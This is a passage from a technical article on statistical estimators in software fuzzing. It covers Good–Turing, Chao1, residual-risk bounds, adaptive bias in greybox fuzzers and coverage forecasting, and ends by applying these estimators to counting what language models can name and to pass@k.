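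Each input follows exactly one path, so if the kinds are paths, the ecologists' formulas apply unchanged. Böhme's main example is the image library libjpeg-turbo, which AFL tested for a week without a crash. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, AFL had found 4,944 paths, 447 of them singletons, so the Good–Turing estimate of the discovery probability was 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 singletons were left, and the estimate had fallen to 0.8 in a million. At AFL's speed, the expected wait for the next new path had risen from a minute and a half to about 15 minutes. Without such an estimate, testers go by the time since the last new path, which depends heavily on luck. That time was 18 minutes at the 12-hour mark and 31 seconds at the 24-hour mark, which wrongly suggests that the search was speeding up.

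The total number of paths was harder to estimate. The Chao1 estimate was about 6,400 after 12 hours and about 5,200 after 24. By the end of the week AFL had found 5,392 paths and was finding few new ones, so the 12-hour estimate was probably too high and the 24-hour estimate was certainly too low.

Böhme then ran AFL on six open-source programs of 44,000 to 3.5 million lines, ten times each for 100 hours. After six hours, Chao1 implied that AFL had found 98.7 percent of the paths it could find in a JSON parser, and the next 94 hours added only 53 paths to the first 2,612. For the XML parser libxml2, the estimates implied totals of about 8,900 paths after 6 hours, 9,900 after 48 and 11,600 after 100. When Böhme stopped AFL at 800 hours, it had found 10,846 paths, more than the totals implied at 6 and 48 hours. For the video library ffmpeg, the implied total fell from about 3,400 paths after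 six hours to about 2,600 after 100.

Böhme reports that the error in the estimated total fell below 10 percent within 12 hours for four of the programs and within 48 hours for the other two. This error was measured against the same estimator's result at 100 hours, so the figures show how soon the estimate stabilized, not how close it was to the true total. From the 18th hour on, forecasts of the number of paths up to four hours ahead were within 2 percent. That test was also undemanding, because after two days even libxml2 gained only about 1 percent in four hours, and a forecast of no new paths would have done about as well. The discovery probability varied by up to four orders of magnitude between programs but by less than a factor of ten between runs on the same program, so the estimate is repeatable. A later study checked whether it is also accurate.

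### Why new code limits the risk of a bug

When a fuzzer has found no bug, the tester wants to know the residual risk, the chance that the next input triggers one. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, connect it to code coverage through two inequalities:

residual risk ≤ discovery probability ≤ expected number of new elements in the next input.

An element is either a bug or a piece of code, such as a basic block (a stretch of code without branches). Because bugs count as elements, every input that triggers a new bug reveals a new element, so the residual risk cannot exceed the discovery probability. Each input that reveals anything new reveals at least one new element, so the average number of new elements per input is at least the share of inputs that reveal any.

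Both steps can greatly overestimate the residual risk. If only one in 100 of the inputs that reveal something new triggers a bug, the discovery probability is 100 times the residual risk. If those inputs reveal an average of 50 new blocks each, the expected number of new blocks per input is 50 times the discovery probability, or 5,000 times the residual risk.

The first inequality holds only if bugs count as elements along with code, because a bug can be in code that the fuzzer has already reached. A division may work for a million inputs and crash on the first one that makes the divisor zero. However, the estimate is based on code alone, since no bug has been found. If each input has a one in 5,000 chance of triggering a bug in well-tested code, 1,000 inputs will miss it 82 percent of the time, and the record of the code they reached will look the same as if the bug did not exist. So the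 inequality always holds for the true discovery probability, but an estimate from code singletons can fall below the residual risk when few singletons are left. The inequality also covers only bugs that the monitoring tools can detect, and AddressSanitizer, for example, does not detect when a program adds up an invoice wrongly.

### Counting runs instead of blocks

Dividing the number of singletons (elements seen in only one run) by the number of runs estimates how many new elements to expect in the next run. In a talk on their paper, Lee and Böhme show five runs with six singleton blocks in total. Good–Turing gives 6/5, which cannot be a probability. But only three of the runs contain these blocks, which suggests an estimate of 3/5 for the probability that the next run will reach a new block.

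The new estimator divides the number of runs that contain at least one singleton by the total number of runs. The leave-one-out check behind Good–Turing also explains why this works. If the tester removes one run, that run reached something all the others missed exactly when it contains a singleton, and the number of singletons in it makes no difference. The statisticians Ma and Chao introduced the method in 1993 for Chinese poems, in which certain characters tend to appear together. Blocks of code do so even more, because a run that enters a function for the first time usually reaches many of its blocks at once.

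Lee and Böhme illustrate the difference with an imaginary program. Most inputs take paths of 20 to 30 blocks, but a few enter a part of the program where the paths are about 1,000 blocks long:

| Runs so far | 1 | 99 | 100 | 189 | 190 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singletons | 23 | 4 | 1,021 | 1,019 | 1,533 |
| Good–Turing | 23.0 | 0.04 | 10.21 | 5.39 | 8.07 |
| Runs with a singleton | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
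| New estimate | 1.0 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The 100th run is the first to enter the long part. It raises the Good–Turing estimate from 0.04 to 10.21, and the estimate is still above 5 almost 90 runs later. The 190th run enters the long part again by a partly different route. The blocks it shares with the 100th run are no longer singletons, but it reaches enough new blocks to raise the number of singletons by about 500. The new estimate counts each of these runs once and barely changes.

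For inputs that reach many elements, Böhme's 2018 paper instead divided the number of singletons by the total number of sightings. The result never exceeds one, but it can be far below the discovery probability. Suppose every input reaches 1,000 blocks and one input in 100 reaches a single new block. The discovery probability is then 1 percent, but only one sighting in 100,000 is new. The formula estimates the share of sightings that are new, so it gives no upper limit on the risk of a bug.

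The new estimator can be computed without a full record of which blocks each run reached. For one program with 14,355 blocks, a day of fuzzing produced 468 million runs, so that record would have more than six trillion entries. Lee and Böhme store only the current singletons, grouped by the run that reached them. When a later run reaches one of these blocks again, the fuzzer drops that block from its group, and when a run reaches new blocks, they form a new group. The number of groups that still contain a block is the number of runs with a singleton. Lee and Böhme also prove that the fuzzer can ignore many blocks. For example, a run that is the only one to reach an "if" test is also the only one to reach whichever branch follows it, so the fuzzer doesn't need to monitor the test. Ignoring such blocks reduced the number monitored by 43 percent on average and made fuzzing faster.

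Lee and Böhme compared the two estimators on eight programs from FuzzBench, Google's collection of fuzzing benchmarks. They switched off the feedback in the fuzzer AFL++, a successor of AFL, so that the search distribution stayed fixed. At each point in a 24-hour campaign, they compared the estimates with what happened when the fuzzer generated as many inputs again, and they repeated this 20 times for each program. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the observed discovery probability:

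| Program | Good–Turing | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| SQLite | 850% | 14% |
| FreeType | 385% | 20% |
| libxml2 | 71% | 11% |
| libjpeg | 209% | 46% |
| zlib | 255% | 148% |
| libpcap | 1,587% | 471% |
| JsonCpp | 126% | 94% |
| libpng | 162% | 110% |

The new estimator's absolute error was about a fifth of Good–Turing's for the median program, but the ratio ranged from 2 percent for SQLite to 95 percent for libpng. One FreeType campaign shows why the new estimator can do better. After 24 hours it had 425 singletons, which came from 59 runs. When the fuzzer generated the same number of inputs again, 58 of the additional inputs reached something new. A libpng campaign had six singletons after 24 hours, each from a different run, so both estimators gave the same answer. That was twice the observed rate, since three of the later inputs reached something new, but with such small numbers chance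 alone could explain the gap.

The difference matters to a tester who plans to stop once the discovery probability falls below some threshold. For SQLite and a threshold of one in 1,000, the right time to stop was after 6.4 minutes. The new estimate reached the threshold after 7.2 minutes, and the Good–Turing estimate after almost six hours. For a threshold of one in 10,000, the right time was after about five and a half hours, but the Good–Turing estimate had not reached the threshold after 24 hours in any of the 20 campaigns. In the median case across programs and thresholds, a tester would have stopped 17 percent too late using the new estimate and 127 percent too late using Good–Turing.

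These results concern the discovery probability, which exceeds the residual risk. To measure by how much, Lee and Böhme used four programs in which blackbox fuzzing finds several crashes within a day, and estimated each crash's probability from longer, two-day campaigns. Good–Turing's average error was between 124 and 3,557 times the residual risk, and the new estimator's was between 39 and 348 times. The true risk was somewhat higher than their figure, because two days of fuzzing will miss the rarest bugs. Even so, most of the remaining gap must come from the first inequality, since nearly all new code is harmless to reach. A better estimate of the discovery probability would not close that part of the gap.

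For a blackbox fuzzer that has found no bugs, the 3/n rule gives a tighter limit than the code-based estimates. In the FreeType campaign, it limits the residual risk to 3/n with 95 percent confidence, while the new estimate is 59/n and the Good–Turing estimate is 425/n. The rule also covers bugs in code the fuzzer has already reached. Once the fuzzer has found some bugs, the code-based estimates become useful for assessing the risk from the rest, because the 3/n rule does not apply to a class of bugs defined by the search itself.

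### How much code the fuzzer could still reach

Testers would also like to know how much code a fuzzer could reach if it ran forever, so that they can tell how nearly finished a campaign is and compare fuzzers without choosing an arbitrary time limit. In *Reachable Coverage* (2023), Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues first looked for the answer by plotting the results of week-long campaigns by 11 fuzzers on 32 programs, which had taken more than a century of processor time. Coverage usually appears to level off on an ordinary time axis, but on a logarithmic axis, where each step means ten times as much fuzzing, it leveled off for only one program.

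They then tested seven estimators, including Chao2, both jackknives and ICE. On five programs of 173 to 570 lines, AFL++ reached everything it could within a million inputs, so the totals were known. All the estimates were too low at first. On two programs the fuzzer got stuck, and the estimates stayed too low until it got unstuck, after generating 10 to 100 times as many inputs. Later, most estimates overshot, by up to 15 percent on average, and then converged on the right total. The jackknife estimators did best overall.

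Six larger programs gave a less encouraging result. The table compares the estimates after one day with what the same campaigns had covered by the end of a week:

| Program | Blocks covered after a day | Range of the seven estimates of the total | Blocks covered after a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| ffmpeg | 15,296 | 15,362–17,237 | 22,555 |
| FreeType | 6,294 | 6,439–7,068 | 7,204 |
| gif2png | 486 | 486 | 506 |
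| JasPer | 3,959 | 4,004–4,517 | 4,584 |
| JsonCpp | 1,113 | 1,113 | 1,124 |
| readelf | 2,716 | 2,782–3,105 | 3,056 |

For five of the six programs, the fuzzer covered more code within the week than any estimator had predicted it could ever reach. For gif2png and JsonCpp, all seven estimators put the amount of code left to find at zero after a day. Liyanage and colleagues call these estimated totals false peaks, after points on a mountain that look like the summit from below. Chao's estimators are only meant to give a lower bound, so a higher total does not contradict them, but a tester cannot use them to declare a campaign finished.

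The estimates may have been unreliable because AFL++ is a greybox fuzzer, whose search distribution changes as it learns. Liyanage and colleagues removed this complication by drawing simulated samples from a fixed distribution, based on how often the fuzzer had hit each block during the week, so the total was known. The estimates were still unreliable until the sample reached about a tenth of the size needed to find everything, after which they came within 3 percent of the total. If full coverage took 30 days, the jackknife would get close after about three. But a tester who does not know the total cannot tell when that point has come. The simulation was also easier than real fuzzing, because it contained no block rarer than those the fuzzer had already hit.

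Analyzing the source code does not reliably provide the missing upper limit. OSS-Fuzz uses a tool that traces which functions can call which others and counts those that a fuzzer could reach. For most of the 138 projects that Liyanage and colleagues examined, fuzzers had already covered more functions than the tool had counted as reachable. The tool can miss calls, and can also count functions that no input reaches.

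Liyanage and colleagues (2025) plan a larger test of the estimators. They propose to generate 100 programs of about 100,000 lines each, with known amounts of unreachable code, and to fuzz each one 100 times. They also propose a check for real programs, whose totals are unknown. Earlier studies treated all the inputs from a fixed period, such as 15 minutes, as a single run. Using 5 or 60 minutes instead should hardly change the estimated total, so a large change would show that an estimator is unreliable. The paper sets out methods and hypotheses but no results. It cites a 2024 study by Kuznetsov and colleagues in which a similar check gave poor results. They estimated how many deliberately altered copies of a program its tests could ever tell from the original, and the estimate depended on whether they counted single test methods or whole classes of tests as runs.

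### Random inputs and chosen inputs

In one of the small programs, the fuzzer leveled off at 104 blocks, although an analysis of the source code counted all 228 as reachable. The fuzzer's record doesn't show whether the other 124 are unreachable by any input, or whether a different fuzzer, or the same one with different starting files, would reach some of them easily. A low residual risk has the same limitation, because it is a probability under one way of generating inputs.

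A program's users generate inputs differently from a fuzzer. Böhme notes that a fuzzer can imitate them by drawing inputs from records of real use, in which case the residual risk is also the rate at which users would run into new bugs. Otherwise, the residual risk must be converted to a risk in use. For example, if no input is more than 100 times as common in real use as in the fuzzer's output, the risk in use is at most 100 times the residual risk.

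This conversion gives no useful limit on the risk from an attacker, who can pick a single input and send it every time. If the fuzzer generates that input with probability p, the attacker makes it 1/p times as common. Even if it is the only input that triggers a bug, so that the residual risk is p, multiplying p by 1/p gives a limit of one, which does not rule out an attack that works every time.

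Bugs of this kind are easy to construct. Files in many formats begin with a fixed identifier, or "magic number", and a program may reject any file without it. Suppose a bug appears only when a file contains two particular four-byte values. A fuzzer that guesses those bytes at random has about a one in 18 billion billion chance of triggering the bug with each input. At the ten trillion inputs a day that OSS-Fuzz was generating in 2018, the first hit would take about 5,000 years on average, whereas someone who reads the source code can type the two values in a few seconds.

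If an attacker runs the same fuzzer, the residual risk indicates how much fuzzing they will need to find a vulnerability. Böhme imagines a client who wants each input to have at most a one in 100 million chance of revealing a vulnerability. At exactly that risk, an attacker whose machine tests 1,000 inputs a second will need about 28 hours on average, or 17 minutes with 100 machines.

Böhme suggests using the estimates to decide when to switch to another kind of tool, such as one based on symbolic execution. Symbolic execution treats the conditions at a program's branches as equations and solves them, so it can work out a magic number instead of guessing it. But the estimators don't work on the results of such a tool, because it is designed never to take the same path twice. Every path it finds is therefore a singleton, and Good–Turing would put the chance of a new path at 100 percent until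 the tool ran out of paths.

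## Fuzzers that learn from what they find

Lee and Böhme had to switch off the feedback in AFL++ for their blackbox tests because their estimator assumes a fixed search distribution. Most AFL++ users leave the feedback on. The fuzzer then adds every input that reaches new code to its seed corpus, the collection of inputs, or seeds, that it copies and alters to make new ones. A blackbox fuzzer can also work from a seed corpus, but it never adds to it.

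Each seed has its own search distribution, which gives the chance that an altered copy of that seed will reach each part of the program. The fuzzer's overall search distribution is the average of these, weighted by how often the fuzzer picks each seed, so the overall distribution changes whenever the corpus grows.

### How one find makes another likelier

Suppose a program reads picture files and decompresses a picture only if the file contains a certain marker. The fuzzer starts with a single seed without the marker. One altered copy in a million contains the marker, and one in 1,000 of those crashes the decompression code. One input in a billion therefore triggers the bug, so a blackbox fuzzer would need a billion inputs on average to find it.

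A greybox fuzzer needs about a million inputs to produce a file with the marker, and it then adds that file to its corpus as a new seed. If altered copies of this seed nearly always keep the marker, about one in 1,000 of them will trigger the bug. If the fuzzer picks its two seeds equally often, the chance that the next input triggers the bug is now about one in 2,000, or 500,000 times what it was before. On average, the fuzzer finds the bug after another 2,000 inputs. *Security Guarantees for Automated Software Testing* (Liyanage, 2021) reports simulations in which a bug's probability climbs in this way during a greybox campaign.

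The estimators greatly underestimate the risk when the fuzzer finds the marker. The fuzzer has run a million inputs without a crash, so the 3/n rule puts an upper bound of three in a million on the residual risk, which is less than a hundredth of the true risk. If the decompression code is the only singleton, the Good–Turing estimate is one in a million, which is 500 times too low. A few inputs later, the fuzzer reaches the decompression code again, so the code is no longer a singleton and the estimate drops to zero.

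With a blackbox fuzzer, the decompression code would have remained a singleton for roughly another million inputs. The estimated risk would have been about one in a million or somewhat less, far above the true risk of one in a billion. So the same formula can overestimate the risk for one fuzzer and underestimate it for the other.

In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found that estimators designed for blackbox fuzzing systematically and substantially underestimated the true risk in real campaigns. When the estimate reaches an acceptable level, an engineer might still have to fuzz for orders of magnitude longer to bring the actual risk down to that level. According to Liyanage, the team measured the error by modifying LibFuzzer to calculate the real discovery probability during a campaign, which they could then compare with the Good–Turing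 estimate and with one based on Laplace's rule.

### Why the bias tends to fade

Böhme and colleagues also gave the first probabilistic analysis of adaptive bias. They proved that, under assumptions Liyanage calls realistic, the bias shrinks as the fuzzer generates more inputs. The proof uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ.

This may be because each new seed changes the mix of inputs less than the one before. If a fuzzer picks all its seeds equally often, the second seed accounts for half of its inputs when it is added, but the thousandth accounts for only 0.1 percent. The fuzzer also adds seeds more and more slowly, since it has less new code left to find. Böhme had already argued in 2018 that the bias vanishes in the limit, so an estimator that converges on the right answer for a blackbox fuzzer also does for a greybox one.

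But a small change in the whole distribution can greatly change the probability of one rare bug. If the fuzzer in the example had 999 other seeds when it found the marker, the new seed would affect only one input in 1,000, yet the bug's probability would rise from one in a billion to about one in a million. The tester cares most about such rare bugs, and a proof that the distribution as a whole is settling down does not limit how much the probability of any one of them can change.

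### Two corrected estimators

Böhme and colleagues estimate the discovery probability and use it as an upper limit on the residual risk. They do not estimate the risk directly because a record without bugs comes mostly from earlier distributions, under which a bug was less likely. They proposed two classes of estimator for the discovery probability, and Lee and Böhme give a formula for one estimator in each class.

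The Reset estimator ignores older inputs and counts singletons only among those generated since the fuzzer added one of its most recent seeds. Suppose the fuzzer has run 100 inputs since then, and two pieces of code were each reached by just one of them. Dividing two by 100 gives 2 percent. This estimate would tend to be too high, which is the safe direction, because code the fuzzer reached long ago may count as a singleton again. But the formula in Lee and Böhme's paper divides by the number of inputs in the whole campaign. After a million inputs, the same two singletons give an estimate of two in a million.

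The Mean Local estimator keeps a separate record for each seed. It applies Good–Turing to each record and averages the results, weighted by the chance that the fuzzer picks each seed next. For a seed with no singletons after n uses, it substitutes 1/(n + 2), the estimate from Laplace's rule. In the example, the fuzzer has used the new seed about 50 times by the 100th input after finding the marker. If that seed has no singletons, its estimate is 1/52. The old seed's estimate is about one in a million, so the average is about 1 percent. That is about 20 times the true risk of one in 2,000, but overestimating the risk is safer than estimating it as zero, as plain Good–Turing does.

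According to Lee and Böhme, Mean Local performed best in the 2021 experiments, and Reset sometimes gave underestimates. In the paper that Lee and Böhme presented at the software engineering conference ICSE in April 2026, they also tested a new version of Mean Local. For each seed, it counts the runs that contain a singleton instead of counting the singletons themselves, as their blackbox estimator does. They ran AFL++ with feedback for 24 hours on the same eight programs as before, 20 times each. The table converts their average errors, which they report on a logarithmic scale, into factors:

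| Program | Reset: times too low | Mean Local: times too high | New version: times too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQLite | 180 | 28 | 2.3 |
| FreeType | 310 | 30 | 10 |
| libxml2 | 100 | 76 | 15 |
| libjpeg | 7,400 | 38 | 22 |
| zlib | 8,500 | 600 | 600 |
| libpcap | 195,000 | 13 | 11 |
| JsonCpp | 1,200 | 740 | 680 |
| libpng | 29,000 | 45 | 42 |

The new version is clearly better for the first four programs and about the same for the others. Its estimates are still typically too high by a factor of about 33, whereas the blackbox estimator's average error was below 150 percent for seven of the eight programs.

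One reason is how Mean Local treats seeds that the fuzzer has added but not yet used. Lee and Böhme's formula gives each of these seeds a 100 percent chance of finding new code, but their discussion of the results gives the figure as 50 percent. If the fuzzer picks an unused seed one time in ten, this default adds at least five percentage points to the estimate, whereas the discovery probability they measured for JsonCpp averaged only 0.1 percent.

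The measured discovery probabilities for the greybox campaigns may also be too high. In the blackbox test, Lee and Böhme counted all the later inputs that reached code not seen before the estimate, and they say they evaluated the greybox campaigns similarly. In a greybox campaign, such a count would include the many inputs that returned to code the fuzzer had only just found. That may help explain why the measured discovery probability for SQLite averaged 9.6 percent with feedback and 0.01 percent without it. If the measured values are too high, Reset's errors were smaller than the table suggests and Mean Local's were larger.

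### Extending a trend

A tester can forecast how productive the fuzzer will be next week by extending a trend that Liyanage noticed. The discovery probability falls roughly along a straight line when both it and the number of inputs are on logarithmic scales, as it would under a power law. For most programs, lines fitted to the first 10,000 inputs explained more than 97 percent of the variation over a billion inputs. But even an error of 0.1 in the slope makes a forecast for 100,000 times as many inputs wrong by a factor of about three.

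For ICSE 2024, Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, in *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, turned this pattern into a forecasting method. They treat each 15 minutes of fuzzing as one run and record which blocks of code the fuzzer reached in it. A 100-hour campaign then has 400 runs, and the method works as follows:

1. For each run i, take the window of runs from number i^0.7 to number i. For run 400, the window starts at run 66.
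2. Shuffle the runs in the window into a random order. Each block still appears in the same number of runs, but the fuzzer's earlier and later behavior are now mixed together. The result resembles the record of a blackbox fuzzer whose fixed distribution is the average over the window.
3. Go through the shuffled runs one at a time. After each, use the singletons and doubletons so far to estimate how many new blocks the next run would reach.
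4. Plot these estimates against time with both axes logarithmic, fit a straight line and extend it. By default, the fit for a 400-run campaign leaves out the first 20 runs.

For example, if the line shows 40 new blocks per run after 100 runs and 20 after 200, it predicts 10 after 400 and 5 after 800. The method fits the line to estimates because the observed rates are too erratic. Many 15-minute periods yield nothing new, and the slope of a line through the observed rates can change considerably as more data arrive.

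Liyanage and colleagues compared their method with the Chao–Jost formula, which assumes a fixed distribution. They ran AFL++ for a week on five programs, 30 times each, and made forecasts after 25 to 125 hours. When they extended the campaign by half its length, the average error on a logarithmic scale was between 0.07 and 0.9 for the new method, depending on the program, and between 0.2 and 2.9 for Chao–Jost. They describe the average difference of 1.47 as one order of magnitude, so the logarithms are apparently to base 10. If so, the largest average errors correspond to factors of about 8 for the new method and 800 for Chao–Jost. Positive and negative errors over the forecast period partly cancel in these averages, so they are a poor guide to how accurate a forecast is for any particular hour.

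For campaigns of more than 50 hours, the new method's median error hardly changed as it forecast further ahead, up to twice the campaign's length so far. Chao–Jost's errors grew, and its forecasts were consistently too low for every program except readelf.

Another test was closer to the decision a tester has to make. Liyanage and colleagues set a target rate for each program, used both methods to predict when the fuzzer would slow down to it, and checked the actual rate around that time. The last two columns give the median result as a multiple of the target, so a perfect prediction would score 1:

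| Program | Target (new blocks per 15 minutes) | Chao–Jost | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreeType | 0.52 | 2.49 | 1.72 |
| gif2png | 0.02 | 1.88 | 1.53 |
| JsonCpp | 0.02 | 2.22 | 1.85 |
| JasPer | 0.12 | 2.54 | 1.37 |
| readelf | 0.22 | 1.97 | 2.43 |

The improvement was statistically significant for the first three programs but not for JasPer. For readelf, the new method did slightly worse, though not significantly. Liyanage and colleagues suggest that adaptive bias matters less for readelf, whose coverage grew steadily and varied little between campaigns. The new method also did slightly worse than Chao–Jost on FreeType in campaigns of up to 50 hours, where it had few points for fitting the line. A tester using either method would typically have stopped while the fuzzer was still finding new code faster than the target rate.

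It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the windows. They are not very local, since the one that ends at run 400 covers more than 80 percent of the campaign. When Liyanage and colleagues extended each window back to the start of the campaign, the error rose only slightly for most programs. The straight line may therefore account for most of the improvement. Under Chao–Jost, the rate falls by the same percentage with every run, so over long periods it falls much faster than under a power law.

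### When singletons equal doubletons

Another approach is to wait until adaptive bias no longer matters. Liyanage's doctoral thesis at Monash University, *Quantitative Decision-Making for Automated Software Testing* (2023), proposed a test for when that happens. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, by Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, describes the proposal. Early in a campaign, singletons usually outnumber doubletons. The hypothesis is that once the two numbers are equal, feedback adds little more and the usual estimators of the total become reliable. From then on, the number of singletons should also be an upper limit on the unseen count.

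The theorem behind the proposal covers only the case in which all kinds are equally likely. If the search is expected to find each kind λ times, the Poisson formulas behind Chao1 give λ times as many singletons as missing kinds, and λ/2 times as many doubletons as singletons. When λ is 2, there are therefore as many singletons as doubletons, and twice as many singletons as missing kinds. With 1,000 kinds, that would be about 271 singletons, 271 doubletons and 135 missing kinds. The ratio of singletons to missing kinds keeps rising as the search continues.

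The limit fails if some kinds are much rarer than others. Adding 10,000 extremely rare kinds would barely change the numbers of singletons and doubletons, but 10,135 kinds would then be missing. The earlier example of 10,000 hidden bugs ruled out any upper limit on the unseen count for the same reason.

For other distributions, the two numbers may never become equal. If the kinds follow a power law, for example, the expected number of doubletons is always less than half the number of singletons. This is a problem for the proposal because discovery in greybox campaigns seems to follow a power law over long stretches.

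Attanayake and colleagues also provide evidence against the assumption that all kinds are equally likely. If all blocks of code were equally likely to be hit, the number of times a fuzzer hits each block would follow a Poisson distribution. For six real programs after a week of fuzzing, an exponential distribution fitted far better. If the blocks' probabilities follow an exponential distribution, the expected number of singletons is always higher than the number of doubletons and lower than the number of missing blocks. The three numbers get closer as the search goes on. After an average of ten hits per block, there will be about 91 singletons and 83 doubletons for every 100 missing blocks. Chance could then easily make the numbers of singletons and doubletons equal, but the number of singletons would be slightly too low to serve as an upper limit on the number of missing blocks.

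The theorem also assumes a fixed distribution, so it does not show that adaptive bias is small when the counts are equal. For example, just before the fuzzer finds the marker, it may have reached all the easily reached code thousands of times. It then has no singletons and no doubletons, so the counts are equal and the supposed upper limit on the missing code is zero.

Attanayake and colleagues plan to test the hypothesis in a registered report, a paper that fixes the methods before data collection. They presented it on February 27, 2026, at a fuzzing workshop of the security conference NDSS in San Diego. They will run AFL++ on real programs with and without feedback, from the same starting seeds, and compare the estimated totals. If the hypothesis is right, the estimates should agree once the greybox fuzzer has as many singletons as doubletons. They will also fuzz ten generated programs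 in which the amount of reachable code is known. They will repeat each campaign 30 times. Each will last a week, or up to two if the singleton and doubleton counts are not equal by then.

Agreement between the two fuzzers' estimates would be good evidence for the hypothesis only if the estimates are also right for the generated programs, since both could be wrong by the same amount. Disagreement would be harder to interpret, because Chao's estimators give only a lower bound, which usually rises as a fuzzer finds more. The slower blackbox fuzzer could therefore give a lower estimate because it has made less progress, even if adaptive bias has no effect. Attanayake and colleagues instead expect it to give a less precise estimate of the same total. Their report contains no results, so it doesn't show whether the criterion works.

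### Gradual drift and sudden changes

These corrections all use the fuzzer's recent behavior to predict what it will do next. Reset assumes the next input will come from roughly the same distribution as the last few thousand. Mean Local assumes it will come from a seed already in the corpus. The forecasting method allows the distribution to change, but only by continuing its existing trend. These assumptions are reasonable when the corpus is large and each new seed makes little difference.

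Ecologists can sometimes correct for larger changes because they know the rule that produced them. In *adaptive cluster sampling*, they also search the plots next to any plot where they find a rare species, so their sample contains too many crowded areas. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out that the Horvitz–Thompson estimator corrects this bias. The estimator divides each observation by the probability that the survey would include it, so an observation with a 10 percent chance counts as ten. A greybox fuzzer also follows a written rule, but its chance of reaching a piece of code depends on which seeds it happened to find earlier, and nobody has a practical way to calculate that chance.

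*Assurances in Software Testing* also suggests measuring the bias during the campaign by comparing predictions with what the fuzzer then finds. If earlier forecasts were consistently too low, a tester could adjust later ones. This works for a persistent error, but it would not have helped the tester foresee that the fuzzer was about to find the marker, because a forecast of no new code would have been correct for a million inputs.

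A searcher that can read the program may change even more abruptly. If a language model finds the check for the marker in the source code and starts every file with the right bytes, the bug's probability goes from one in a billion to about one in 1,000 in a single step. Nothing in the earlier record would have let Reset, Mean Local or a fitted line predict this.

The tester can discard the old record after such a change and start again, but this takes many runs under the new strategy. A fuzzer that runs 1,000 inputs a second produces a million new inputs in 17 minutes, but an agent that changes its approach every 20 sessions gives the tester at most 20 sessions under each strategy. Even if all 20 find nothing, they give only a loose upper limit on the chance that the next session finds something, and that limit stops applying when the agent changes its approach again.

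## Estimating what an AI model can do from a limited number of samples

A language model that answers the same prompt repeatedly is much more like a blackbox fuzzer than an agent is. If each answer starts from a blank conversation, it cannot depend on earlier answers. The model chooses each word at random, with probabilities that depend only on its trained weights, the prompt and the words written so far. As long as the developer does not change the model, the answers are independent draws from a single search distribution, as the classical estimators require.

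### Counting the theorems a model can name

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, use these estimators to work out how many mathematical theorems and human diseases a model can name. Their method, KnowSum, has five steps:

1. Ask the model the same question many times.
2. Look up each answer in outside sources and discard those that don't exist. The sources are Wikipedia, MathSciNet and ProofWiki for theorems, and a database of 11,872 human diseases.
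3. Merge different names for the same thing, such as "Pythagorean theorem" and "theorem of Pythagoras".
4. Count how many theorems turned up once, twice and so on.
5. Use the smoothed Good–Toulmin estimator to forecast how many new theorems further answers would contain, and add them to those already seen.

They asked nine models for 20 theorems 30,000 times, which makes 600,000 answers per model, and for 50 diseases 3,000 times. They then forecast what 100 times as many further answers would add. The theorem columns count only results with "theorem" in their name:

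| Model | Theorems seen | Estimated total | Diseases seen | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 1,777 | 7,564 |
| Llama 3 3B | 1,035 | 1,331 | 1,374 | 3,002 |
| GPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 | 523 | 706 |
| Mistral 7B | 753 | 1,194 | 859 | 1,276 |
| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 589 | 1,096 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 444 | 1,162 | 763 | 763 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 148 | 241 | 193 | 752 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 | 213 | 686 |
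| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 | 298 | 306 |

Some model rankings change when estimates of unseen theorems are included. GPT-3.5 named more theorems than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o has the higher estimated total. Li and colleagues find this second ranking more plausible because OpenAI trained GPT-4o on more text.

To test the method, they shuffled each model's answers, hid up to three quarters of them, and forecast how many theorems would appear only in the hidden part. The forecasts closely matched the actual numbers. This is good evidence for forecasts up to three times the size of the record, but the totals in the table extrapolate 100-fold. The logarithmic limit on reliable forecasts is roughly 13-fold for 600,000 answers. There are also closer to 30,000 independent runs than 600,000, because a model that has just listed a theorem is unlikely to list it again in the same run.

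Li and colleagues chose a factor of 100 because the estimates hardly rose beyond a factor of about 80. That might suggest that the models had little left to name, but the formula levels off for any record. It uses only the first few counts, for instance f1 to f6, and as the number of further answers grows, the forecast approaches

6f1 − 15f2 + 20f3 − 15f4 + 6f5 − f6.

This formula resembles the second-order jackknife, 2f1 − f2, but has more terms. It forecasts that the invented bug search would find 70 new bugs in 100 times as many further runs and 71 in unlimited runs. The logarithmic curve and the power law fitted to the same search predicted totals of 224 and 764 bugs after 100,000 runs, well above the 130 implied by this formula.

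The large weights of alternating sign also make the estimates erratic. For Mistral 7B, the method estimates 1,723 diseases of particular parts of the body but only 1,276 diseases in total. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, it estimates 515 theorems but only 478 mathematical results, including theorems. Errors of this size could easily reverse the order of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

A more basic problem is that a model may be able to name many theorems that rarely appear in its answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet named only 120, presumably because it repeated the famous ones, while the much weaker Llama 3 3B named 1,035. In another test, Li and colleagues asked each model 1,000 times to invent a dream job for itself, and Gemini 1.5 Flash gave only three different jobs. The estimated total was ten, but the model can clearly name more jobs than that.

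KnowSum therefore estimates how varied a model's answers to one prompt are. Clearer instructions, longer lists and settings that make word choice more random all increased both the number of theorems seen and the estimated total. A prompt that asked for theorems in topology would give another search distribution. Li and colleagues add that a model can name a theorem without understanding it.

### From one attempt to many

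A tester running a benchmark knows how many tasks it contains and wants to estimate how many of the unsolved ones the model would solve with more attempts. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts solves a task. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

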